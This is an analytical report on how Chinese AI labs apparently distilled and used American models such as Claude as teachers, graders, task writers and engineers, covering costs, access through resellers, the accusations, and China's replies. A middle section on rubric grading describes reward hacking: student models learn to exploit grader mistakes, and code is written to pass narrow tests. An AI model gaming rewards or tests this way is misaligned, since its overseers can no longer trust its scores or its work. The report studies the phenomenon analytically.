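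Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the students solved 402 and 359. Full reasoning cut failures by 30%, from 141 to 98. If the tasks were a random sample, the margin of error on the 8.6-point gap would be about five points either way, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole gap. This calculation ignores the somewhat different scores that training the same model twice can give.

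The student's score of 80.4% is level with those of the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek models in DeepSeek's V4 comparison, at least on this benchmark. Even the student trained on summaries solved more than 70% of the tasks, so the teacher's output is less valuable but still quite useful when its full reasoning is hidden.

The two scores don't measure how much either student learned from Claude, because that depends on how well the student did before training. If the students started at 70%, the summaries added almost nothing and the full traces added about ten points. If they started at 40%, the summaries added 32 points and the full traces added only nine more than that. The scores also don't measure how well the students would do at work unlike software repair.

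OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) said that some of the benchmark's tests were faulty and that material from it had leaked into models' training data. These problems cast more doubt on the two student models' scores than on the gap between them. If both models had memorised some of the solutions, those tasks would raise both scores and could hide part of the gap.

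OpenAI reported a similar result in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November. O’Shei (2026) summarises the experiment in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Student models learned coding and defensive security work through supervised fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning. Those given exact reasoning traces did better than those given summaries.

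Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in showing that their hidden reasoning is worth protecting. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that student models without the full traces could achieve equivalent gains after further reinforcement learning. This need not contradict OpenAI's finding, because its student models had only a little reinforcement learning. Full traces may mainly give a student model a head start, which would most help a developer without the computing power for long reinforcement learning.

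### The student's own ability

A student model's abilities also depend on how many of the teacher's outputs its developer can obtain and how much computing power the developer has for training, according to the Frontier Model Forum. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) gives a formula for classical distillation that predicts the student's loss from its size, the amount of text it trains on and the quality of the teacher.

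Researchers have found that when a good teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of computing power, which is greater for larger students. Beyond that point, ordinary training does as well or better. A stronger teacher can produce a worse student if the gap between their abilities is too large.

These results do not apply directly to a company that buys answers from Claude. Busbridge and colleagues trained their students from scratch on the teacher's full probabilities, whereas the company fine-tunes an existing model on text, so their formula cannot predict how many exchanges a particular Chinese model would need to match Claude. The warning about a large gap probably still applies, because a weak student may copy the form of an expert solution but be unable to carry out the steps.

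Training a model on American models' answers takes much less computing than building the original model. As a rough estimate, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. One pass of a 72-billion-weight model over 54 million tokens, the estimated size of the bilingual Shanghai dataset, would therefore take about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second could do that much arithmetic in 16 hours, although a model of this size needs several chips just to fit in memory. Even 80 billion tokens would take only about 24,000 chip-hours, less than 1% of what DeepSeek reported for the full training of V3. Building the original model is expensive, but developers can avoid that expense because good open-weight models are free to download.

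### What a harvested dataset costs

The cost of collecting answers is roughly

exchanges × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

API prices vary between models and change often, so the examples below use Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 4.5 at its release in November 2025, which were $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

Suppose a developer wants 5,000 correct solutions to hard maths problems. If the teacher matches o1-mini's performance on AIME, it succeeds in 70% of attempts and writes about 9,900 tokens each time. The developer then needs about 7,140 attempts, or 71 million tokens of output, which cost about $1,800. The questions are short and add little to the cost. As O'Shei points out, customers pay for reasoning tokens, so the developer pays for the full reasoning even if it receives only a summary.

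If specialists wrote the solutions instead, at $50 an hour and two hours each, the same 5,000 examples would cost $500,000, nearly 300 times as much. The ratio depends heavily on the assumed wage and speed, but even at $10 per solution, the specialists would cost $50,000.

The same method gives a rough cost for a large campaign. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies. If each exchange had 20,000 tokens of input, as when a coding agent sends several files, and 5,000 of output, the input would cost $1.6 million and the output $2 million. Perhaps only one exchange in ten would make a good training example. Buying those 1.6 million examples from specialists at $100 each would cost $160 million, compared with $3.6 million for all 16 million exchanges.

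Later campaigns may have been larger. According to 许, Anthropic said in October that it had turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At the prices above, each trillion tokens would have earned Anthropic $5 million to $25 million, depending on the mix of input and output.

The comparison with specialists leaves out some of the developer's costs. The developer still has to choose the prompts, check the answers and remove duplicates, and it may lose its accounts before it has finished. Specialists can also solve problems that the teacher model never solves, however many answers the developer buys.

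### The teacher's ceiling

Huang and colleagues thought the main technical weakness of distillation was that the teacher model's ability limits the student's, so a laboratory that relies on it has to wait for someone else's next breakthrough. They also worried that young researchers would become good at collecting answers from OpenAI's models and never learn to develop methods of their own.

A student model can sometimes surpass the teacher model whose answers it was trained on. Developers can filter the teacher's answers so that the student learns from its best attempts rather than its average ones. They can also use reinforcement learning to let the student practise problems for which they have no example from the teacher. Both methods work best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. In a field such as legal advice, a developer that uses the same American model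 to write the examples and judge the student has no independent way to tell when the student has surpassed that model.

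## American models as graders, task writers and engineers

In reinforcement learning, the student model writes its own answers, so the developer can train it without solutions from a teacher model. Training still requires tasks, software in which the student can attempt them, and a score for each attempt. An American model can supply all three, along with much of the code that runs the training.

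### How a judge's verdict becomes a reward signal

In the example of the company training its model to write Korean business letters, Claude is the grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a rubric produces a score. For each criterion, the grader decides only whether the draft meets it. The training software then divides the combined weight of the criteria met by the total weight. A rubric can also list faults, such as promising a refund that nobody approved, and a draft earns points for each fault it avoids.

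Grading against a rubric works better than asking the judge for an overall mark. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on medical questions. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and narrowed the difference between small and large judges.

Suppose the letter rubric gives 4 points for answering the customer's complaint, 3 for the right level of politeness, 2 for explaining what happens next and 1 for fitting on a page. The student writes four drafts of one letter.

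| Draft | Criteria met | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All except length | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| B | All except politeness | 0.7 | +0.47 |
| C | Politeness and length | 0.4 | −0.94 |
| D | Complaint only | 0.4 | −0.94 |

A score of 0.7 is good if the other drafts got 0.4 and poor if they got 0.9. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard training method, therefore compares each score r with the rest of its group:

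A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The result is the draft's advantage. Here the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the first draft's advantage is 0.3 divided by 0.21, or about +1.41. The software then adjusts the student's weights to increase

Σ Aᵢ × log S(yᵢ | x),

where S(yᵢ | x) is the student's probability of writing draft i in response to request x. Apart from a limit on how far the student can move in one step, this is the supervised fine-tuning loss with its sign reversed and a weight on each answer. Drafts A and B become more likely, and C and D less likely.

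Every token in draft A gets the same adjustment, including those in the paragraph that took it over a page, so the student learns little from one letter. Over thousands of letters, surplus paragraphs lose more points than they gain, and the student learns to leave them out.

If all four drafts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that letter. This is common with pass-or-fail scoring. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries. Scores differed within only 6.5% of groups under a pass-or-fail reward, compared with 44% under a graded reward.

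Renting a grader costs little. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run of 50 steps, costing about $12 in total, in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded each answer against about seven criteria. The student's average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over the first three passes through the data, then fell. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid per judgment, the letter company's 160,000 gradings would cost between $50 and $1,165. Grading a coding agent's work costs more because the records are long. At $5 per million tokens, the input alone for 160,000 records of 50,000 tokens each would cost $40,000.

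In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude as a reward model by sending it rubric-based grading tasks. DeepSeek's whole campaign involved just over 150,000 exchanges, and grading was only one of its purposes. Unless each exchange covered many answers, that is too few to grade a large training run, but it would be enough to train or check DeepSeek's own grader.

### Why the student need not resemble its grader

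The student generates its own text, and training makes the text that scores well more likely. Nothing in the formula directs the student towards what the grader would have written. A grader that writes mediocre letters may still recognise the best of sixteen, so the student can become a better writer than its grader. The student stops improving when the grader can no longer tell the drafts apart.

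The student model picks up the grader's preferences. *Judging the Judges* found that changing the grader changed the trained model even when the rubric stayed the same. A company whose grader favored long answers would probably end up with a long-winded model.

It can also pick up the grader's mistakes. Suppose draft C apologises warmly "for the inconvenience" without mentioning the complaint, and the judge wrongly gives it the 4 points for answering the complaint. The scores are now 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4, and the advantages are +1.07, 0, +0.53 and −1.60. Training therefore makes draft C more likely. Draft B, which did answer the complaint, has an advantage of 0, so training does not reinforce it.

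Occasional random errors of this kind would average out, but a repeated error grows because the student writes more and more of whatever earns undeserved points. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this growth by training a small Qwen model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 25 steps, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the criteria for which the student had just begun to earn credit. All three judges rejected 39% of the new credits at the first check and 65% by the end.

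With a stronger grader, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the student with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the student with the stronger grader kept improving to the end. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, most often giving full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

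A stronger grader cannot make up for a bad rubric. Even when the model was trained with the stronger grader, judges who compared answers without the rubric preferred the version from before training. After training, the model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

A developer with little access to American models could use them as Mahmoud and colleagues did, for occasional checks on a cheaper grader. The team also found a check that needs no outside judge. The student model answers a question with the rubric in view, and the software then compares the probability of that answer with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the student learns the rubric's requirements. In all four main training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop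 training.

### Rewards that need no judge

For some tasks, ordinary software gives a better score than any judge. A unit test runs code on a known input and checks the output. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the ones before. These checks run on the developer's own machines and cost almost nothing. According to DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1, the team scored mathematics and code by fixed rules and avoided trained graders because the student might learn to exploit them.

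Tests can have gaps too. If a test tries a function on only three inputs, the student can pass with code that returns the right output for just those three. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also points out that the approach depends on having a verifiable answer.

The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the results. A Chinese laboratory can therefore make progress in these areas without an American model to grade its work. Lacking that grader would hurt it most in work that requires judgement.

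Even strong American models have limits as graders. When METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, had several of them score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Writing tasks and building environments

A unit test is useful only when paired with a task. To train a model to repair software, a developer needs a faulty program, a description of the fault, and a test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards. The developer also needs an environment, which is a sealed-off copy of the program with the right files, libraries and databases, where the model can run commands thousands of times without harming anything. Real services are poor substitutes because many have no public interface and few would allow that much traffic.

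The Seoul laboratory, whose model struggled with database code, could have Claude take a working open-source program, break one of its database queries, and write the bug report and a test. The laboratory would run the test on both versions and discard the task unless the test passed on the working version and failed on the broken one. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called Scale-SWE that divides this work among three AI agents. One builds the environment, another writes the tests and the third writes the problem statement.

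The difficulty has to suit the student. Suppose it attempts each task eight times and solves it with probability p. The attempts will differ, and so teach it something, with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

At p = 50% this is 99%, but at p = 1% or 99% it is only 8%. A developer could take thousands of hard problems from the internet and find that its student learns almost nothing from them. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) addresses this by having a model rewrite existing tasks to be harder, easier or just different, depending on how the student is doing. If the student never solves a problem, an easier version can prepare it for the original.

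Too much detail in a task can also spoil it. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) gives the example of a task that tells the student to check the logs, verify the state of the database and then undo the last change. The student only has to follow the steps. The paper's system makes its tasks vague so that the student has to work out what to ask and in what order.

Models can write environments in bulk. Earlier researchers built 400 by hand for one project, according to *SPADE* (2026). *Agent World Model* (2026) describes software that generated 1,000, each with its own database, covering areas such as shopping, finance and travel. In *Envs-FORGE*, four methods each used between 2.3 and 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 working environments. At Claude Opus 4.5's price for output, 2.9 million tokens would cost about $73, or 73 cents per environment. Ten thousand environments would cost about $7,300,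 plus the cost of the computers that run them.

Anthropic said in February that one aim of the foreign distillers it had caught was to generate the tens of thousands of unique tasks that reinforcement learning needs. In a September 2026 threat report, it described how several companies did this.

Zhipu used Claude to write tasks, supply solutions and build the tests. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it also turned public lists of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises. It used another American company's best model as the teacher model to solve them, and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's responses.

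Xiaomi used Claude to reconstruct software environments from records of developers using its own MiMo models, so that a new model could practise on similar jobs. The tasks were realistic because the requests came from people with real work to do. Xiaomi also used Claude to clean up long conversations, to write new ones, including both the developer's requests and the model's replies, and to judge the quality of some answers.

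METR asked models to create new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, which suggests a limit to what models can design. Training tasks don't have to be as good, since a developer can discard broken ones automatically and an adequate task still gives the student model some practice. But the result is a reason to doubt that a model could plan a whole training curriculum in an unfamiliar field.

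### Sorting and cleaning data

According to Anthropic, Zhipu used Claude to score and filter training data, and to clean up reasoning traces it had extracted from Claude earlier. Most of the exchanges Anthropic counted over ten days in June were for this cleanup.

Extracted traces need cleaning because they may contain leftover instructions from the prompt that extracted them, switch language halfway through or repeat themselves. A student trained on them would learn to reproduce these flaws. Filtering is closer to grading. Claude might rate 100,000 traces from 1 to 5, and the developer would train only on those rated 4 or 5.

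These jobs probably do not need the strongest model available, at least when the instructions are clear. A good open-weight model could do most of the easy work, such as removing stray tags. The choice of model could matter more for harder work, such as spotting a subtle mistake in a long proof, because a weaker model might miss the mistake and leave it in the training data.

Anthropic could see what Zhipu sent to Claude but not what Zhipu did with the answers. Its statement that Zhipu "likely used these outputs throughout its training pipeline" is therefore an inference. Anthropic does not estimate how much Claude's answers improved the GLM models.

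### Engineering, and how much it speeds up research

Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure for developing models and its reinforcement learning environments, and to advance its research on model architecture, according to Anthropic. SenseTime used Claude to write the software that turned purchased Claude conversations into training data, and then to launch and monitor training runs. Monitoring a run means watching for crashes, failed chips or a sudden rise in the student's loss, and restarting from a saved copy if necessary. Engineers otherwise do this at all hours, so having an agent do it frees some of a laboratory's scarcest staff.

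Nobody outside these companies has measured how much time Claude saved them. Studies of other programmers give a rough idea. In a trial from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and randomly chose which tasks could involve AI. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both results are consistent with no effect, since the margins of error run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

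The true benefit was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part for the same reason. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most. It also measured the tools of late 2025, which the 2026 models have since surpassed.

A separate analysis by METR (2026) probably errs in the other direction, overestimating the speedup. It covered 5,305 records of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A model judge estimated how long each job would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By those estimates, the staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code. METR treats this as a soft upper limit because people give Claude the jobs it does quickly, including some they would not otherwise have done.

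For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team with unusual access to Anthropic estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, saying that it contained confidential details that might help competitors move faster.

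A foreign customer should expect a much smaller gain than Anthropic gets. Anthropic's staff have internal models that outsiders cannot buy, and they informally estimate that these models speed up their work about twelvefold. They also have plenty of chips for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why even a large gain in researchers' speed produces a smaller gain in overall progress. Better models come partly from larger training runs, which faster programming does not provide. The rest comes from better methods, and finding those takes computing power for experiments as well as people's time.

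Cotra assumes that people and experimental computing matter equally, in which case the rate at which a lab finds better methods rises only with the square root of its researchers' speed. She also estimates that doubling overall progress would require methods to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which implies that methods account for half to two-thirds of normal progress. If Claude doubled the speed of everything researchers do at a lab in Beijing, the lab's methods would improve 41% faster and its overall progress would be 21% to 28% faster. If Claude only cut their working time by 18%, as in METR's trial, overall progress would be 5% to 7% faster.

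This crude model leaves out whatever the laboratory gains by training on Claude's answers, and it treats all research work as equally easy to speed up. Still, it suggests that ordinary coding help is useful but would not, on its own, let a laboratory with far fewer chips catch up.

### What a developer keeps

Some of these uses produce something a developer can keep using for years, while others end when the developer's account closes.

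| Use of the American model | What the developer keeps | What it must buy again |
|---|---|---|
| Grading during training | The scored answers | Scores for each new answer the student writes |
| Cleaning and filtering | The finished data | The same work on new data |
| Writing tasks, tests and environments | All of them, as files and code | Harder tasks as the student improves |
| Writing infrastructure code | The code | Repairs and new features |
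| Monitoring training runs | The trained model | Monitoring of the next run |

Grading depends on continued access more than the other uses do. Old scores are of little help in a new training run because the student model will write different answers. A developer can train its own grader on the old scores, but that grader will become less reliable as the student's answers grow less similar to the ones it was trained on.

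An existing open-weight model may be good enough to replace a closed one as a grader. On medical answers, Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B agreed with their panel on 92.1% of criteria, compared with 92.6% for GPT-5. OpenAI cannot withdraw GPT-OSS-120B because it is open-weight. A small Chinese model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreed on only 61.9%, mostly because it gave credit too easily, although larger Chinese models may do better. The test used answers from a weak student model, and answers from a model close to the frontier may be harder to tell apart.

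Environments last only if they consist of code. Some developers instead have a model simulate the environment, for example by making up a travel-booking site's replies. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) argues that this can work well because training does not need perfect realism. But if Claude simulates the site, the developer needs Claude for every step of every attempt.

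Even tasks in code teach a student model almost nothing once it solves them 99% of the time. *SPADE* offers a way around this by training the model that designs the environments together with the student, so that the tasks get harder as the student improves. A developer that got this to work with open-weight models would not need to return to an American model for new tasks.

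## How Chinese companies obtained access, and on what scale

None of the three American providers lists China among the places it serves, and Anthropic also refuses to serve Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The Chinese laboratories that had Claude grade answers and write tasks therefore reached it through intermediaries or under false names. Anthropic accused seven of these laboratories in its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which gives the fullest account of how they gained access.

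### Resellers and false accounts

The laboratories mostly went through resellers. A reseller holds many accounts with an American provider and forwards its customers' requests through them, so a request from Beijing may look to the provider like one from a customer in Japan. According to Anthropic, resellers open these accounts under false identities and often pay with fake or stolen cards. Some use credentials stolen from real customers. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replaced the accounts Anthropic banned, and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

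Several laboratories may use the same network. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, and it switched to the second when Anthropic banned the first. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Many of a reseller's customers, like the Shanghai programmer with the payroll program, have nothing to do with training models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the web companion to an October 2026 report by the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), likewise says that the presence of a reseller does not prove that all its customers are distilling.

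MiniMax, a Shanghai company, apparently built its own reseller. Anthropic traced a shell company back to MiniMax and found that it sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax set up the service to collect customers' exchanges for training. That is plausible, but a business that only wanted to make money from programmers who cannot buy Claude or GPT directly might offer the same models.

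### Shared subscriptions and purchased transcripts

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI described other ways Chinese companies gained access in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (September 2026). The companies sent some requests through cloud providers and others through aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one interface and hide details about the user. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

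Subscriptions save money because subscribers pay a flat fee, while API customers pay for every token. The estimated cost of $3.6 million for the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in February is based on API prices, so it may be too high.

A laboratory can also buy answers that Claude has already given to other users. Some resellers save their customers' exchanges, often without telling them, and sell the transcripts. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations. The buyer cannot choose the questions, but it needs no account with Anthropic, so Anthropic cannot count its purchases or stop them by banning its account.

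### Customers who asked for Kimi and got Claude

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests over one ten-day period, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and used them to train its own models.

DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers who used its models through outside coding tools. Xiaomi instead saved customers' sessions with its MiMo models and later put the same requests to Claude to produce training data, without giving Claude's answers to the customers. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended the free trial of one MiMo model to attract developers whose sessions it could reuse. Most of the traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending, but this is only suggestive, since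 free trials are also a common way to launch a product.

This gave the developers realistic training material but compromised the customers' privacy. Their requests contained names, email addresses, company data and working passwords, which went to an American company the customers had not chosen to deal with. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers.

The practice also creates a problem for anyone who tests Chinese models through their makers' APIs. Zhang and colleagues found resellers whose "GPT-5" resembled a small Chinese model. At Moonshot the substitution went the other way, and a tester whose Kimi requests went to Claude would have credited Kimi with Claude's work. Anthropic does not report that this happened in any published test. Testers can rule it out by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves.

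### The accusations in order

American companies had suspicions well before 2026. As early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people apparently linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

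In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives' select committee on China that China should not advance "autocratic AI" by "appropriating and repackaging American innovation", as quoted in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. Google reported attempts that month to extract Gemini's abilities and said that such attacks had increased over the previous year. Then, on 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and gave figures for each. By April, xAI, the maker of Grok, had made similar accusations, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee.

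The White House joined the accusations on 23 April with a memo from Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser. He also warned distillers that, as detection improves, companies that build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the results, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 10 June Anthropic sent a letter accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba of a campaign larger than the three earlier ones combined. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and several senior American officials accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property. But OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

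The security agencies' joint advisory AA26-251A, published on 8 September, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (which trades abroad as Z.ai). Anthropic's threat report of the same month covers all of them except StepFun and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime, bringing the number of accused companies to eight.

### The figures for each company

All the figures by company come from Anthropic and cover only Claude. The daily averages are totals divided by the number of days, counting "May to July" as three full months.

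| Company | Disclosed in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | June | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | September | 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | February | 3.4 million | hundreds | not given | – |
| Moonshot | September | 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | May to July | 250,000 |
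| DeepSeek | February | 150,000 | not given | not given | – |
| DeepSeek | September | 12.1 million | not given | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| MiniMax | February | 13 million | not given | not given | – |
| Zhipu | September | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 400,000 | more than 1,500 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic gave no count for SenseTime. For DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together, it counted about 24,000 accounts in February.

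Adding up the Exchanges column would overstate the total because some periods overlap. Alibaba's two figures, which add up to about 180 million, both include the 36 days from 1 May to 5 June. If Alibaba's traffic was steady over the 45 days of the first count, about 23 million exchanges fell in the overlap and were counted twice. The total from 22 April to the end of July would then be about 157 million.

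SCSP gives a total of 44.8 million exchanges for four companies, using the February and June disclosures, which can be added because they cover different periods. However, the four figures SCSP lists add up to 45.35 million. It probably reached the smaller total by adding Alibaba's 28.8 million to Anthropic's rounded total of 16 million from the February disclosure. Anthropic's later figure for Alibaba is more than three times as large as either total.

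The periods also differ in length, which can make one company look worse than another. Moonshot's September total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's. Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose those 14 days in July, and they may have been unusually busy. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, almost twice its average.

Exchanges vary in size. In one, a company may ask Claude to score a short answer, while another may contain several files of code. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up reasoning traces it already had, and Moonshot used some of its exchanges to answer customers. The figures count only exchanges that Anthropic could detect and attribute, so they are minimums for the companies' use of Claude, but not for the number of new training examples. They also omit purchased transcripts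 and everything the companies took from GPT or Gemini.

DeepSeek's count rose about 80-fold, from 150,000 to 12.1 million. Much of the increase is probably real growth, but Anthropic also improved its detection during the year, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

### How Anthropic identified the companies

In February, Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with "high confidence" by matching IP addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and the infrastructure behind the accounts. Other companies had sometimes seen the same people behave the same way on their own platforms.

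Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and data from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. The timing of the MiniMax traffic fitted that company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

This is good evidence that people at these companies were using Claude. A few curious employees could account for a few thousand exchanges, but hardly for millions, and accounts that share payment methods and send synchronised requests suggest an organised effort. The evidence of what the companies did with the answers is weaker, because that happened on their own computers. Anthropic has published descriptions and totals but not the underlying records. It also favours tighter chip export controls, and argued in the February announcement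 that distillation strengthens the case for them. SCSP, which shares Anthropic's concern about distillation, calls the numbers "provider-reported allegations".

The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI contains little that can be used to check Anthropic's numbers. The agencies give only "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" for all six companies. They also say that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. They list the American models that each company used, but parts of those lists are hard to believe as written.

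The agencies state that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, GPT-5 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but the list still cannot show that the original R1 depended on models that came out after it.

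The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a licence allowing anyone to build on it, so distilling it is authorised. The agencies also state that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, in which Zhipu tried to use the model and gave up because of its safeguards. Its account of Moonshot names only Opus. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish, but they do not cite any.

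These errors and gaps make the advisory a poor source for what happened in 2024 and 2025. They do not clear the companies, because Anthropic's evidence about Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek in 2026 is much more specific and does not depend on the advisory.

### China's answers

The Chinese government has answered the accusations in more detail than the companies have. DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but that was before Anthropic made its accusations. Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about the supply of chips, as SCSP notes, but that denial does not address its use of Claude.

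Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to the advisory by telling the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributing China's progress to self-reliance, according to the Associated Press's *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026).

China's commerce ministry has responded at greater length, first on 27 July, after American threats of sanctions over Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), its spokesperson said the accusations lacked any evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models appear after American ones. The ministry seems to be suggesting that a company cannot copy a model in so little time, but the short interval doesn't rule out copying. A company can start collecting answers the day an American model comes out, as MiniMax's quick switch showed, and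 fine-tuning on them takes far less computing than pre-training. Given the short interval, the Chinese companies probably already had strong models to fine-tune.

China's Ministry of Commerce addressed the subject again on 9 September, the day after the advisory, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry called distillation a "neutral technical method" that model developers everywhere use, including American ones. It accused Washington of using security agencies to protect a few companies' commercial interests. It offered talks but promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

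American officials largely accept distillation as a technique. The advisory describes it as legitimate and useful, and Kratsios wrote in July that it "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios. They object to covert collection on a large scale. The commerce ministry's September statement does not discuss false identities, stolen cards or customers' requests sent abroad. It comes closest when it calls the American companies' geographic restrictions unfair terms and says the companies abuse their strong position to impose them.

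That complaint has some merit, because Anthropic will not sell Claude even to a Chinese company willing to pay and obey every rule. If that refusal is unfair, it is a reason to challenge the restriction. It would not excuse paying with stolen cards, or Moonshot and DeepSeek passing on customers' data.

American companies are also open to a charge of inconsistency, because they defend the free use of other people's text while forbidding the use of their own. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that they trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking, and that several face lawsuits over it. Courts may yet decide that such training is lawful, but until then the companies' position is awkward.

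### American models built on Chinese ones

The commerce ministry also charges that Americans distil Chinese models, which is true, and some say so openly. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions about topics the Chinese government censors. Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron models, which are based on Meta's Llama, partly on reasoning traces from R1.

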